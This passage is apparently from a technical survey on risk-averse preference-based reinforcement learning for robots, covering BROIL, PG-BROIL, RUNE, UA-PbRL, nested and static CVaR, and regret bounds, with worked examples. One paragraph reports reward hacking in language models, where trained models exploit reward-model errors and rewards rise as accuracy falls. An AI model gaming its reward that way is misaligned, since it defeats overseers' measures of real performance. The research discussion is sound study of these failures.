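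When the set of states is finite and the effects of the robot's actions are known, BROIL becomes a linear program. Its variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The expected return under any candidate reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and CVaR adds only variables for a target return and the shortfalls below it. A laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

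The blend does not protect against randomness in the environment, because $v(\pi,R)$ is already an average over everything that might happen on a trip. If a workshop collision scored −50 under every candidate reward, the short route would have an expected return of 8.8 under all of them. BROIL would then take the short route at every $\lambda$ and every level, and the robot would still hit something on 2% of trips.

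### Where each candidate puts its zero

The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward matters when CVaR compares several candidate rewards. Suppose the program adds 100 to both returns under the candidates that protect the mat, giving 60 for crossing and 104 for going round. These candidates still predict the same choices. The mean return is still 1 higher for crossing, but the worst fifth now contains only candidates under which the mat does not matter. The CVaR is 10 for crossing and 4 for going round, so even the most cautious robot crosses.

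Brown and colleagues offer a second version of BROIL that removes this problem, though they introduce it for other reasons. It subtracts the demonstrator's return from the robot's under each candidate reward, so any constant added to both cancels. If the demonstrator went round the mat, crossing scores 6 or −44 and going round scores 0, wherever the zero point is set. The switch between routes again comes at a weight of 0.95.

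In one of their tests, a robot saw a single demonstration on a grid of white and red cells, in which the demonstrator kept to the white ones. Two versions of the method were compared at the most cautious setting, with all the weight on CVaR. The version that used plain returns took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells also carried penalties under many of the candidate rewards. The version that subtracted the demonstrator's return avoided red cells entirely. This test used a demonstration and another used only a prior, so neither involved people's comparisons.

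### Learning the blend from experience

A robot arm has continuous joint angles and rarely knows its own dynamics exactly, so the linear program does not apply to it. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted BROIL to such robots under the name PG-BROIL. The program runs the current policy, scores every run under each of $N$ candidate rewards, and finds the candidates under which the policy does worst. It then changes the policy using a weight for each action:

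$$w_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(r_i)\,A_i(s_t,a_t)\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbf 1[v_i\le v^*]\Big)$$

$A_i$ is the action's advantage under candidate reward $r_i$, $v_i$ is the policy's expected return under that reward, and $v^*$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of those returns. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 only for the candidates with the lowest returns. With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary training on the average reward. Scoring the runs under many rewards takes more computation but no more robot experience.

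The formula is flawed when one candidate has much of the probability. For the mat at level 0.2, the quantile is the return under the harmless candidate, so the indicator includes that candidate's full probability of 0.9. A robot that puts all the weight on CVaR would move towards crossing, because $5\times(0.9\times6-0.1\times44)=5$ is positive. The worst fifth should include only 0.1 of the harmless candidate's probability, which gives $(6-44)/2=-19$ and moves the robot away from the mat. The error is small when there are many distinct candidates, each with a small probability.

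Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL with preferences on three tasks, using Bayesian REX to sample candidate reward functions. In TrashBot, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish in a white area and keep out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between runs that a person had steered. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. Its five comparisons came from a setting where a certain region was never in the way, but in some test runs the region lay between the arm and the target.

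| Task and measure | One best-fitting reward | Mean of the candidates | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in the unseen region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

Caution did not reduce performance in either task. In TrashBot, the comparisons accidentally made white ground look valuable because the better runs spent more time there. The robot with one best-fitting reward collected easy points by staying on white ground. Several candidate rewards gave white ground a negative value, so PG-BROIL could not rely on it and went for the rubbish. In Reacher, the comparisons contained no information about the unseen region, and its value ranged from −1 to 1 across the candidates. The best-fitting reward and the mean both happened to make the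 region attractive, but PG-BROIL avoided it because some candidates penalised it.

The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three comparisons. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 points on average, against 1.7 for the best of the other methods. The other methods in all three tasks included a risk-averse imitation method that applies CVaR to the outcomes of runs under a single reward. That method collected only 1.1 pieces of rubbish in TrashBot. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the method handling the wrong kind of uncertainty.

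These results are less certain than they look in the table. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the best $\lambda$ they found, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A designer who does not know the true reward could not choose $\lambda$ that way. Training also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero, where the robot should be most cautious. The program kept only 20 candidate rewards, so the worst 5% in TrashBot was just one of them. In another table in the same paper, PG-BROIL spent 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 5.9. In every task, the researchers chose the features by hand, including one that marked the unseen region in Reacher.

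### Disagreement as a reason to explore

Doubt about a reward can also be a reason to go and look. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models and pay the robot for reaching states on which they disagree:

$$r_t=\hat r_{\mathrm{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\mathrm{std}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The second term is the standard deviation of the three predictions. The method, RUNE, shrinks $\beta_t$ towards zero during training, so the robot explores early and later concentrates on the mean prediction. The idea is that asking people about clips from uncertain states is more informative.

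The two kinds of candidate have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15 on the mat. With $\beta=1$, the robot would score crossing at 20 and head straight for the mat. A cautious method could reverse the sign in the same formula and score crossing at −10. Any penalty above one fifteenth of the standard deviation would make the robot go round the mat.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on simulated manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher. With 2,500 answers from the teacher, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 64% to 80%, although it varied by 40 points or more between the five runs. In a simulator, a visit to the mat does no harm and may produce the comparison that settles its value. The bonus would steer a physical robot towards places where nobody knows what harm it might do. RUNE's final policy is not cautious either, because once the bonus has faded it maximises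 the mean reward predicted by the three models.

A robot can act cautiously while asking questions out of curiosity. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses only caution, lowering each estimated reward according to how uncertain it is. This is common when a program must learn from a fixed set of recordings. *OPRIDE* (2026) combines caution with curiosity. It uses pessimistic estimates to shortlist policies, then asks for a comparison between runs of the two policies whose values are most in dispute. With this approach, the household robot would go round the mat while asking the owner about it.

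### A spread for every reward

Xu and colleagues apply CVaR jointly to uncertainty about the reward and randomness in the environment. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs in which people have compared some kinds of run much more often than others.

It begins by counting each run's wins and losses in the comparisons. A run's chance of beating an average run is very uncertain after one comparison and becomes clearer with more. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, represents this for a run $\tau$ with two numbers, $a_\tau$ for wins and $b_\tau$ for losses, which both start at 1. When the states are continuous, a neural network predicts the two numbers, so comparisons of one run also inform the estimates for similar runs.

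The reward of a run is the logarithm of its odds of beating the average run, which fixes the zero point. The program improves an initial guess by repeating the update

$$e^{r'(\tau)}=\frac{\dfrac{a_\tau}{e^{r(\tau)}+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j\frac{n_{\tau j}\,e^{r(j)}}{e^{r(\tau)}+e^{r(j)}}}{\dfrac{b_\tau}{e^{r(\tau)}+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j\frac{n_{j\tau}}{e^{r(\tau)}+e^{r(j)}}}$$

where $n_{\tau j}$ counts how often people preferred $\tau$ to $j$. In effect, the Beta distribution adds $a_\tau$ wins and $b_\tau$ losses against an average run. This stops the reward of a run that always loses from falling without limit.

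It also limits how bad an accident can look. Suppose one kind of run ends in a collision and loses all 20 of its comparisons with average runs. If the program counts votes directly, $a_\tau$ is 1 and $b_\tau$ is 21, and the update settles at $\ln(1/41)$, or −3.7, whether the collision scuffs a crate or breaks a hand. A worse accident that people saw only once would score $\ln(1/3)$, or −1.1, which is better than the score for the scuffed crate. The estimate for a rare event moves towards the average, so any caution about it has to come from the spread.

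To learn that spread, a second network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. The program draws rewards from these predictions, applies the update a fixed number of times, and trains the network to match the results. Xu and colleagues prove that the update reaches the best-fitting value from any starting point. With enough updates, all the samples would therefore reach the same value, so the spread depends partly on how many updates the program applies. This makes the spread a rough indicator of uncertainty rather than a posterior probability.

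The final stage trains a quantile critic on the sampled rewards and a policy that maximises CVaR, with the score so far added to the state. The critic treats the noise at each step as independent, as if the owner might mind the mat at one step and not at the next, but doubt about a reward persists for the whole run. If each of 100 steps is uncertain by 1 point, independent errors add up to about 10 points, while a shared error adds up to 100.

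### What UA-PbRL gained

In Risky Ant, a simulated four-legged robot walks from one corner of an area to another. Inside a circle in the middle of the area, random noise disturbs the robot's movements, and each step there counts as a violation. Xu and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds and compared the average over all test runs with the average over the worst tenth.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.1 | Violations per run |
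|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PbRL | −1815 | −3092 | 58.4 |
| Standard PbRL with a quantile critic | −1583 | −2922 | 68.5 |
| Ensemble of rewards with a risk-averse policy | −1677 | −2592 | 51.2 |
| UA-PbRL without CVaR | −1768 | −2635 | 53.2 |
| UA-PbRL without the learned Beta prior | −2061 | −2577 | 44.4 |
| UA-PbRL | −1896 | −2215 | 21.8 |

Compared with standard PbRL, UA-PbRL lowered the mean return by 4%, improved the worst tenth of returns by 28%, and cut violations by 63%. The ablations, which remove one part at a time, suggest that the parts work together. Without CVaR, the learned distribution barely reduced violations, and CVaR with an uninformative prior reduced them by only a quarter. A quantile critic alone gave the highest mean return but also the most violations, so estimating the spread of returns did not make the robot cautious unless the objective used that estimate.

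At the stricter level of 0.05, violations fell slightly further, to 19.1, but the worst tenth of returns dropped to −2420. In a similar task with a swimming robot, UA-PbRL reduced violations from 333 to 114 per run, again with a small loss of mean return.

The results in three simulated mazes were less consistent. In one maze, violations fell from 121 to 5 with little variation. In another, UA-PbRL averaged 86 violations with a standard deviation of 86, and its CVaR was −17 with a standard deviation of 59, compared with −60 for standard PbRL. The spread across the four seeds is so large that UA-PbRL may learn the safe route in some runs and fail to in others.

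Xu and colleagues also used human labels from a public collection for two simulated walking and running robots. UA-PbRL had the best CVaR on all four datasets. On one of the walking datasets, its worst tenth averaged 659, against 223 for standard PbRL, and it committed no violations. On one of the running datasets, that average rose from 134 to 184, with standard deviations of 63 and 49.

The human preferences in these tests do not include judgements of the danger, because people labelled the original tasks before Xu and colleagues added a one-in-ten chance of a large penalty whenever the robot ran too fast or leaned too far. UA-PbRL avoided these behaviours because they were rare in the recordings and its estimates for them were uncertain. The same mechanism could have discouraged slowing down near a person if that had been the rare behaviour.

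### Two kinds of uncertainty in one region

Risky Ant also does not show which kind of uncertainty the robot was avoiding. The noise makes the recorded runs in the circle more varied, so each kind of run receives fewer comparisons. The circle is thus where outcomes depend most on chance and where the reward model has the least evidence. A robot that avoided only one of these uncertainties would still have a reason to walk round it.

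In a gridworld version of the task, Xu and colleagues varied how strongly the teacher preferred the risky route. The learned mean changed while the spread stayed roughly stable, which suggests that the spread reflects the recordings more than the strength of the preferences. The experiment doesn't show whether the spread comes from chance or from having few comparisons, because the number of comparisons per segment ranged from 1 to 1,277 and the noisy cells were still the ones with fewer. A better test would include a noisy region with many comparisons and a calm one with few.

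The scripted teacher favoured risk. In the mazes, it preferred the risky route 60% of the time. In Risky Ant, it chose the run with more steps in the circle whenever the two returns were within 10 points. UA-PbRL was cautious despite these answers, which is impressive if the circle is dangerous but a failure of risk alignment if the user actually likes risk.

### When no candidate contains the hazard

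CVaR is an average of the candidates' values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest one. If every candidate scored crossing the mat between 9 and 10, the robot would cross at any CVaR level and any $\lambda$, even if the owner would have scored it −40.

In the Reacher experiment, the arm avoided the unseen region only because the researchers had given that region its own feature, which let the sampler try negative values for it. Without that feature, every candidate reward would have scored the region like any other empty space, and nothing would have steered the arm around it.

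In the workshop, the comparisons give so little information about how bad a collision is that the prior determines whether any candidate reward penalises it heavily. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over collision rewards down to −500, the short route has an expected return of about 4.9 on average over the candidates and close to 0 over the worst 5% of them, so optimising either figure favours the long route. If the prior stops at −50 and people give the same answers, the short route has an expected return of at least 8.8 under every candidate, and BROIL takes it even at its most cautious setting.

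Common engineering choices can prevent reward models from representing how severe a hazard is, without anyone noticing. Liang and colleagues, for example, restrict each reward model's output to between −1 and 1 per step to keep the models on a common scale. A collision that lasts one step can then lower a run's return by at most 2 points, however much three such models disagree about it.

Another weakness of ensembles is that their members learn from the same answers and so tend to make the same mistakes. If each model's error is a shared part plus a part of its own, the differences between models reveal only the second part. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about models that judge the output of language models.

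Experiments with language models support this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, but some errors appeared in every member and the hacking continued. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first became more accurate at school mathematics. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Both experiments averaged or otherwise combined the judgements, and neither involved a robot or a physical hazard. However, three robot reward networks trained on the same 500 harmless trips are unlikely to be more independent than the judges in these experiments.

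More data does not necessarily help. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that are uncertain how the world responds to their actions and apply CVaR to this uncertainty at every step. They prove that the agent underestimates a policy's value by an amount that grows with its risk aversion and halves when the amount of data quadruples. Caution should shrink this way if, as they assume, the data covers everything the policy does and the true model is among the candidates. But comparisons between harmless trips can bring an ensemble into agreement without providing any information about collisions, and its caution would then fade before it had learned about the danger.

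A designer who suspects a hazard can add a candidate reward function by hand. In the mat example, with all the weight on CVaR at level 0.05, adding a candidate that scores crossing at −40 makes the robot go round the mat once that candidate's probability exceeds 0.6%. But this only helps with hazards the designer thinks of. Adding such a candidate for every unfamiliar object would again produce a robot that avoids red flooring in case it is lava. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

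## Optimising the worst outcomes under a learned reward

A designer can apply CVaR to the robot's returns under a learned reward just as under a hand-written one, for example by fitting the reward model to comparisons as usual and then training the policy with a CVaR gradient. This protects against harmful chance events in the environment, which caution about the reward alone does not. Working out how many runs and comparisons the robot would need to come close to the best policy is harder, and a small body of theory tries to do so.

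### What comparisons of whole runs leave open

In most of this theory, a person compares complete runs, so their answers depend only on total returns. Suppose a workshop trip has two steps, loading a part and carrying it, and a total return of 10. The reward could be 5 for each step, or 15 for loading and −5 for carrying. As long as every trip keeps the same total, comparing whole trips could not distinguish these versions. But a rule that forbids any step worth less than 0 would rule out the trip only in the second version.

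Zhao and colleagues therefore require a risk measure for preference-based learning to depend only on the returns of whole runs. Static CVaR clearly qualifies, because it is the CVaR of the return $R(\tau)$ over all the runs that a policy might produce. Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the run. If $\tau_h$ is the run up to step $h$ and $H$ is the last step, then

$$W_H(\tau_H)=R(\tau_H),\qquad W_h(\tau_h)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(W_{h+1}(\tau_{h+1})\big)$$

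where the CVaR is taken over the states that might come next. The nested value of the policy is $W_1$.

Nested CVaR is more often defined with step rewards, as the reward for the current step plus the CVaR of the next state's value. Zhao and colleagues prove that this definition and the one above give the same number whenever the return is a sum of step rewards. By the time the robot reaches a given step, its earlier rewards are a fixed amount, which adds to the CVaR. The way the program divides the return among the steps therefore doesn't affect the result. The definition above also covers returns that do not divide into steps, such as those of a hospital robot whose second ten minutes of delay are much worse than the first.

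### Two policies with the same returns

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference between static and nested CVaR with an example whose printed probabilities add up to 1.2. A simpler example avoids the problem. Suppose that a run first enters one of two equally likely branches, and that each branch then ends in one of two equally likely returns. At level 0.75, the values are:

| Policy | Returns in one branch | Returns in the other | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
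|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 8 | 4 or 4 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| B | 0 or 4 | 4 or 8 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Both policies return 0 in a quarter of runs, 4 in half and 8 in a quarter. The worst three quarters of runs average $(0+4+4)/3$, or 2.67, so both policies have the same static CVaR.

For nested CVaR, the program first evaluates each branch. Policy A's uncertain branch is worth

$$\frac{0.5\times0+0.25\times8}{0.75}=2.67$$

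and its other branch is worth 4. At the start of the run, the robot therefore faces an even chance of 2.67 or 4, which gives

$$\frac{0.5\times2.67+0.25\times4}{0.75}=3.11$$

The same steps give values of 1.33 and 5.33 for policy B's branches, and 2.67 for the whole policy. A robot that maximises nested CVaR therefore chooses A. This choice comes entirely from the designer's choice of measure, because people who compare finished runs would see the same mixture of returns from both policies, and their answers would give no reason to favour A.

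Zhao and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative than static ones, and so does *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which applies them to language models. Policy A is a counterexample, because its nested value is higher than its static value. Static CVaR can exclude the return of 8 completely, but nested CVaR evaluates the uncertain branch separately, and the worst three quarters of that branch include some runs that return 8.

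Nested CVaR can be too cautious about repeated small losses and yet less cautious than static CVaR about one serious accident. Suppose a trip has six steps, each with an independent 5% chance of losing one point. At level 0.05, nested CVaR assumes a loss at every step and gives −6, although six losses would occur on only one trip in 64 million. Static CVaR gives −1.7. Suppose instead that each step has a 1% chance of a collision, which ends the trip with a return of −50, and that all other trips return 10. About 5.9% of trips end in a collision, so the worst 5% are all collisions and static CVaR is −50. Nested CVaR raises the 1% to 20% at each step, which over six steps gives a 74% chance of a collision and a value of −34.

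Nested CVaR has an advantage after a bad start. In the loading-bay example, a robot that maximises static CVaR switches to the short route after a jam. A robot that maximises nested CVaR still takes the long route, because at the fork it compares −14 for the short route with 8 for the long one, regardless of what happened earlier.

### One reference for every comparison

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm for risk-sensitive RLHF with a proven rate of learning. "Iterated CVaR" is the paper's name for nested CVaR. The robot first runs an arbitrary policy once and records the result as a reference. After each later run, a person says whether it was better than the reference.

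The program keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and every dynamics model consistent with what the robot has seen. It then plans with the most favourable combination. This approach, called optimism, is a standard way to explore because either the policy performs as well as predicted or the robot learns that the reward function or dynamics model it used was wrong.

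Policy regret is the accumulated shortfall against the best policy, and Zhao and colleagues count the shortfalls of both policies in each comparison. They object that comparing with a random reference makes this regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. An arbitrary reference policy never improves, so they count its shortfall again in every episode. Chen and colleagues' algorithm reuses a recording of the reference run, so the robot performs a bad reference run only once. The objection would be serious if the robot had to repeat that run in every episode.

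Ni and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that a fixed reference does not distort the objective either, because it subtracts the same amount from every return. A poor reference could still make people's answers uninformative. If the reference recording showed a collision, people would prefer almost any clean run to it, and the program would learn little about which clean run was best.

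Chen and colleagues prove that after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K H^3}{\alpha^{H+1}}}\left(\sqrt{H D_P}+\sqrt{\frac{D_R}{m}}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $D_P$ and $D_R$ measure how varied the possible dynamics and rewards are, and $m$ is the smallest slope of the link function, which turns a difference in returns into a probability of preference. The regret grows with the square root of $K$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

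The power of $\alpha$ is much less encouraging, since it multiplies the bound by about 36,000 with six steps at level 0.05. Some such penalty is unavoidable even when the rewards are known. Chen and colleagues also construct problems with known rewards where every algorithm's regret contains a factor of $\alpha^{-(H-1)/2}$, or about 1,800 here. At every step, nested CVaR counts only the worst twentieth of the next states. A decision that the robot reaches only after five such unlucky steps, or once in 3.2 million runs, can therefore determine the whole objective.

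### How RA-PbRL chooses what to try

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, RA-PbRL, can optimise either static or nested CVaR, and it doesn't need step rewards or a fixed reference. It assumes that the return of a run is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(\tau)=\langle\phi(\tau),w\rangle$$

The program is given the features $\phi(\tau)$, which in the workshop might be the number of collisions, the duration and the number of parts delivered, and has to learn the weights $w$. Because the features can depend on anything in the run, the best action may depend on the whole history, so RA-PbRL uses policies that map every possible history to an action.

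In each episode, the program first updates its estimate of the dynamics by counting which states followed each action. It keeps every model whose probabilities for the next state differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(2KHSA/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ is how often the robot has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. Even a tiny problem needs many visits. With 4 states, 3 actions, 6 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, this limit excludes nothing until the robot has tried an action in a state 35 times. It falls to 0.1 after about 14,000 tries.

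The program treats the reward similarly. It fits the weights to the answers by least squares and keeps all weights whose predictions about past comparisons are close to those of the fitted weights. It then discards any policy if another policy has a higher CVaR under every remaining combination of reward and dynamics.

The program picks the two surviving policies whose CVaRs could differ most. The robot runs both, and a person compares the results. As evidence accumulates, both policies approach the best one, whereas Chen and colleagues' reference stays fixed.

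This procedure is not cautious while the robot is learning. In the workshop at level 0.05, the short route has the better CVaR if a collision is worth more than 5. RA-PbRL therefore can't discard the short route until it has ruled out every value above 5, and the most direct evidence comes from trips that end in a collision. Chen and colleagues' optimism has the same effect. If the remaining rewards valued a collision anywhere from −500 to 9, their program would plan as though it were worth 9, whereas a method like BROIL would give extra weight to −500.

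### What caution and rare states cost

Without the logarithmic factors, the upper bound on RA-PbRL's regret for static CVaR is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(S^2A\,H^{3/2}+d\right)\sqrt K$$

where $d$ is the number of trajectory features. For a fixed average regret, the number of episodes that this bound requires grows with $1/\alpha^2$. Moving from level 0.4 to 0.05 would take 64 times as many.

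Ni and Lai show where the $1/\alpha$ comes from with a short example. If a run returns 0 with probability $p \le \alpha$ and 1 otherwise, its CVaR is $1-p/\alpha$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in $p$ becomes an error of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in the CVaR. In the workshop, misjudging the collision rate by half a percentage point changes the short route's estimated mean return by 0.3 and its estimated CVaR at level 0.05 by 6.

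For nested CVaR, the bound becomes

$$\frac{H^{3/2}}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{w_{\min}}}+\frac{B\,d}{\kappa\,b\,v_{\min}}$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step, and $v_{\min}$ is the corresponding probability for a feature. $B$ and $b$ are the largest and smallest sizes of a nonzero feature, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the link function. If some state turns up once in 10,000 runs, the first term is 100 times as large as it would be if every state turned up in every run. A feature that rare makes the second term 10,000 times as large.

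Static CVaR avoids this factor because it can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most $1/\alpha$. Nested CVaR can multiply probabilities by that much at every step, so over a long run it can treat a very rare state as almost certain. The minimum also covers all policies, so a state that only a poor policy would reach, and only occasionally, still weakens the guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues argue that both minima are unavoidable in some problems. Their examples use a chain of states that the robot usually leaves early, and its choice matters only at the end. In the example for rare features, a wrong choice at the end leads to a slightly worse outcome, which the program has few chances to observe.

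Their example for rare states does not work as printed. The first state in the chain also has a probability greater than $\alpha$ of leading to an outcome worth 0.2. No outcome later in the chain is worse, so nested CVaR is 0.2 whatever the robot chooses at the end. Removing the transition to that 0.2 outcome would fix the example.

The lower bound for static CVaR is of the order $(S^2A+d)\sqrt K$ and is based on an earlier proof for a risk-neutral method. It doesn't contain $\alpha$, so it doesn't show how much of the $1/\alpha$ factor in the upper bound is necessary. Ni and Lai have since partly reduced this factor. When the robot already knows the dynamics and the answers follow the preference model, their algorithm's regret grows with $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$, so lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.05 would require 8 times as many episodes instead of 64. Their bound still contains $1/\alpha$ when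 the robot has to learn the dynamics.

### Testing RA-PbRL

Zhao and colleagues first tested RA-PbRL on a small problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, at levels 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, averaging 50 trials for each setting. Regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes at first and more slowly after a threshold, which matches the theory. Results varied more between trials at the smaller levels. RA-PbRL had lower regret than both Chen and colleagues' algorithm and PbOP, a risk-neutral method from 2022.

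The design of these comparisons favours RA-PbRL. PbOP maximises the mean return, so it should do worse on regret measured by CVaR, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm optimises nested CVaR even in the tests that measure static CVaR. The regret formula also adds the regret of two policies per episode, which would count the reference policy's regret against Chen and colleagues' algorithm every time. The results show that RA-PbRL can work on a tiny problem, but a fairer baseline would optimise the same static CVaR with a simpler method of choosing comparisons.

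The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous states and actions. A program, rather than a person, compared 1,000-step runs by their true cumulative reward. Training used 10 million steps and 10,000 comparisons. RA-PbRL had lower regret than the other algorithms, and its regret fell as the risk level rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that taking more risk also makes useful behaviour easier to discover.

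HalfCheetah required a different program from the one in the proofs. Zhao and colleagues represented the dynamics, the reward and the policy with linear functions and trained them by gradient descent. If an update moved the parameters further than the theoretical limit allowed, the program reversed it. This check uses an idea from the confidence sets, but the bounds proven for finite problems do not apply to this program.

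The task rewards running forward and has no built-in accidents, so results on it are weak evidence about rare harm. Collecting 10,000 comparisons from real people would also be a problem. A run of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds in the standard simulator, so watching the pairs side by side at normal speed would take almost 140 hours.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Every bound assumes that the true reward is among the program's candidate rewards. For RA-PbRL, this means the designer must already have chosen features that distinguish the relevant harms. If a single feature counts all collisions, scuffing a crate and breaking a hand get the same weight, however many comparisons are collected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they chose linear rewards for simplicity. Linear rewards are still flexible because a feature can be any function of the run, but the designer has to supply that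 function.

The link function is a more serious difficulty. All three algorithms require it to be specified in advance, and their guarantees require its slope to stay above zero over the whole range of possible returns. Zhao and colleagues call $\kappa$ a Lipschitz coefficient, which normally means an upper limit on the slope, but their proof uses it as a lower limit. Their static bound has no such factor, although the proof seems to require one.

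With the logistic link function, the smallest slope depends on how much the returns can differ:

| Largest difference in return | Chance that a person prefers the better run | Smallest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 |
| 60 | practically 100% | about $10^{-26}$ |

Zhao and colleagues assume that returns lie between 0 and 1. Under the logistic function, people would then choose the best possible run over the worst only 73% of the time. Anyone who understood the clips would be much surer that a broken hand was worse than a clean trip. If the scale is widened to match what people would actually choose, the slope becomes tiny and the guarantee almost useless. In the workshop, where a collision is worth 60 less than a clean short trip, the reward term in Chen and colleagues' bound would grow by a factor of about $10^{13}$. The same saturation that hides the severity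 of accidents from a reward model therefore makes the required number of comparisons impossibly large.

Planning is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues assume that a program can find the best policy once it knows the reward and the dynamics, and they describe how to do so by working backwards through every history. Their printed formula for static CVaR maximises the shortfall below the target return instead of minimising it. This is easy to correct, but the number of histories is a harder problem. By their definition, a six-step run contains five decisions. With 4 states, 3 actions and one starting state, a policy must choose an action for each of 22,621 histories, so there are $3^{22{,}621}$ deterministic policies. RA-PbRL must also compare the policies with one another under every remaining reward and model. No physical robot could do this exactly, and Zhao and colleagues list the amount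 of computation among the problems for future work.

Restricting the form of the reward makes planning easier. If the return is a sum of step rewards, a policy needs only the current state to optimise nested CVaR, and it also needs the total reward so far to optimise static CVaR.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Ni and Lai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Nested CVaR | Static or nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
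| What the person compares | A new run and a fixed reference | Two new runs | A new run and a fixed reference |
| Form of the return | Sum of step rewards | Weighted sum of features of the whole run | Sum of step rewards, each a weighted sum of features |
| What the policy depends on | Current state | Whole history | Current state and score so far |

### When some answers are wrong

Ni and Lai's work is the most direct successor to RA-PbRL. They consider an adversary who sees each true answer and can reverse up to $C$ of them. Reversed answers matter more under CVaR than under the mean, because an error about one of the worst runs can count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much.

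Their algorithm limits the influence of surprising comparisons. Before it receives an answer, it calculates how uncertain the reward is for the features of the new run. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program gives the comparison less weight. A reversed answer can then move the estimated reward only a limited distance. When the robot knows the dynamics, the regret is at most of the order

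$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

Here $d$ is the number of reward features. At level 0.05, risk aversion makes the term for ordinary learning about 4.5 times larger and the term for reversed answers 20 times larger.

The weighting has a drawback for safety. The program treats the first comparison that shows an unfamiliar accident as unreliable, so accurate evidence of the danger would also count for less.

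Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a two-step problem with nine choices and four outcomes. They used level 0.2, 6,000 comparisons and four ways of choosing which 20 answers to reverse. Over ten trials, the average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, about half that of a version with equal weights. When the algorithm also had to learn the dynamics, its average regret was about 3,600, compared with about 6,000 for the equal-weight version.

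A third version ignored the possibility of reversed answers and sometimes had even lower regret. Its confidence sets were smaller, so it explored less. Protecting against reversed answers can therefore increase regret overall over a few thousand comparisons. However, the smaller sets became unreliable as the number of reversed answers grew. With known dynamics, they contained the true reward in eight of ten trials with 60 reversed answers and in none with 80.

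Twenty wrong answers in 6,000 is a very low rate for people. If a fixed share of answers is wrong, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the bound no longer shows that the average regret shrinks. Mistakes that the link function already predicts do not count towards $C$, but the designer has to know how often people make them.

### Simpler methods that might transfer

Some methods for language models avoid confidence sets and exhaustive planning. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues that puts CVaR into the usual RLHF objective. The method maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses instead of all responses. A robot could use the same objective with runs in place of responses. This would require only a reward model and enough sampled runs, although runs on a physical robot are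 harder to produce than text from a language model. The method would also not protect against a reward model that scores accidents too high.

The language-model version of nested CVaR is harder to transfer to robots. When a language model adds a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, so most of the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. A robot also faces random events, such as wheels slipping or people stepping into its path, and it has to learn how likely these are.

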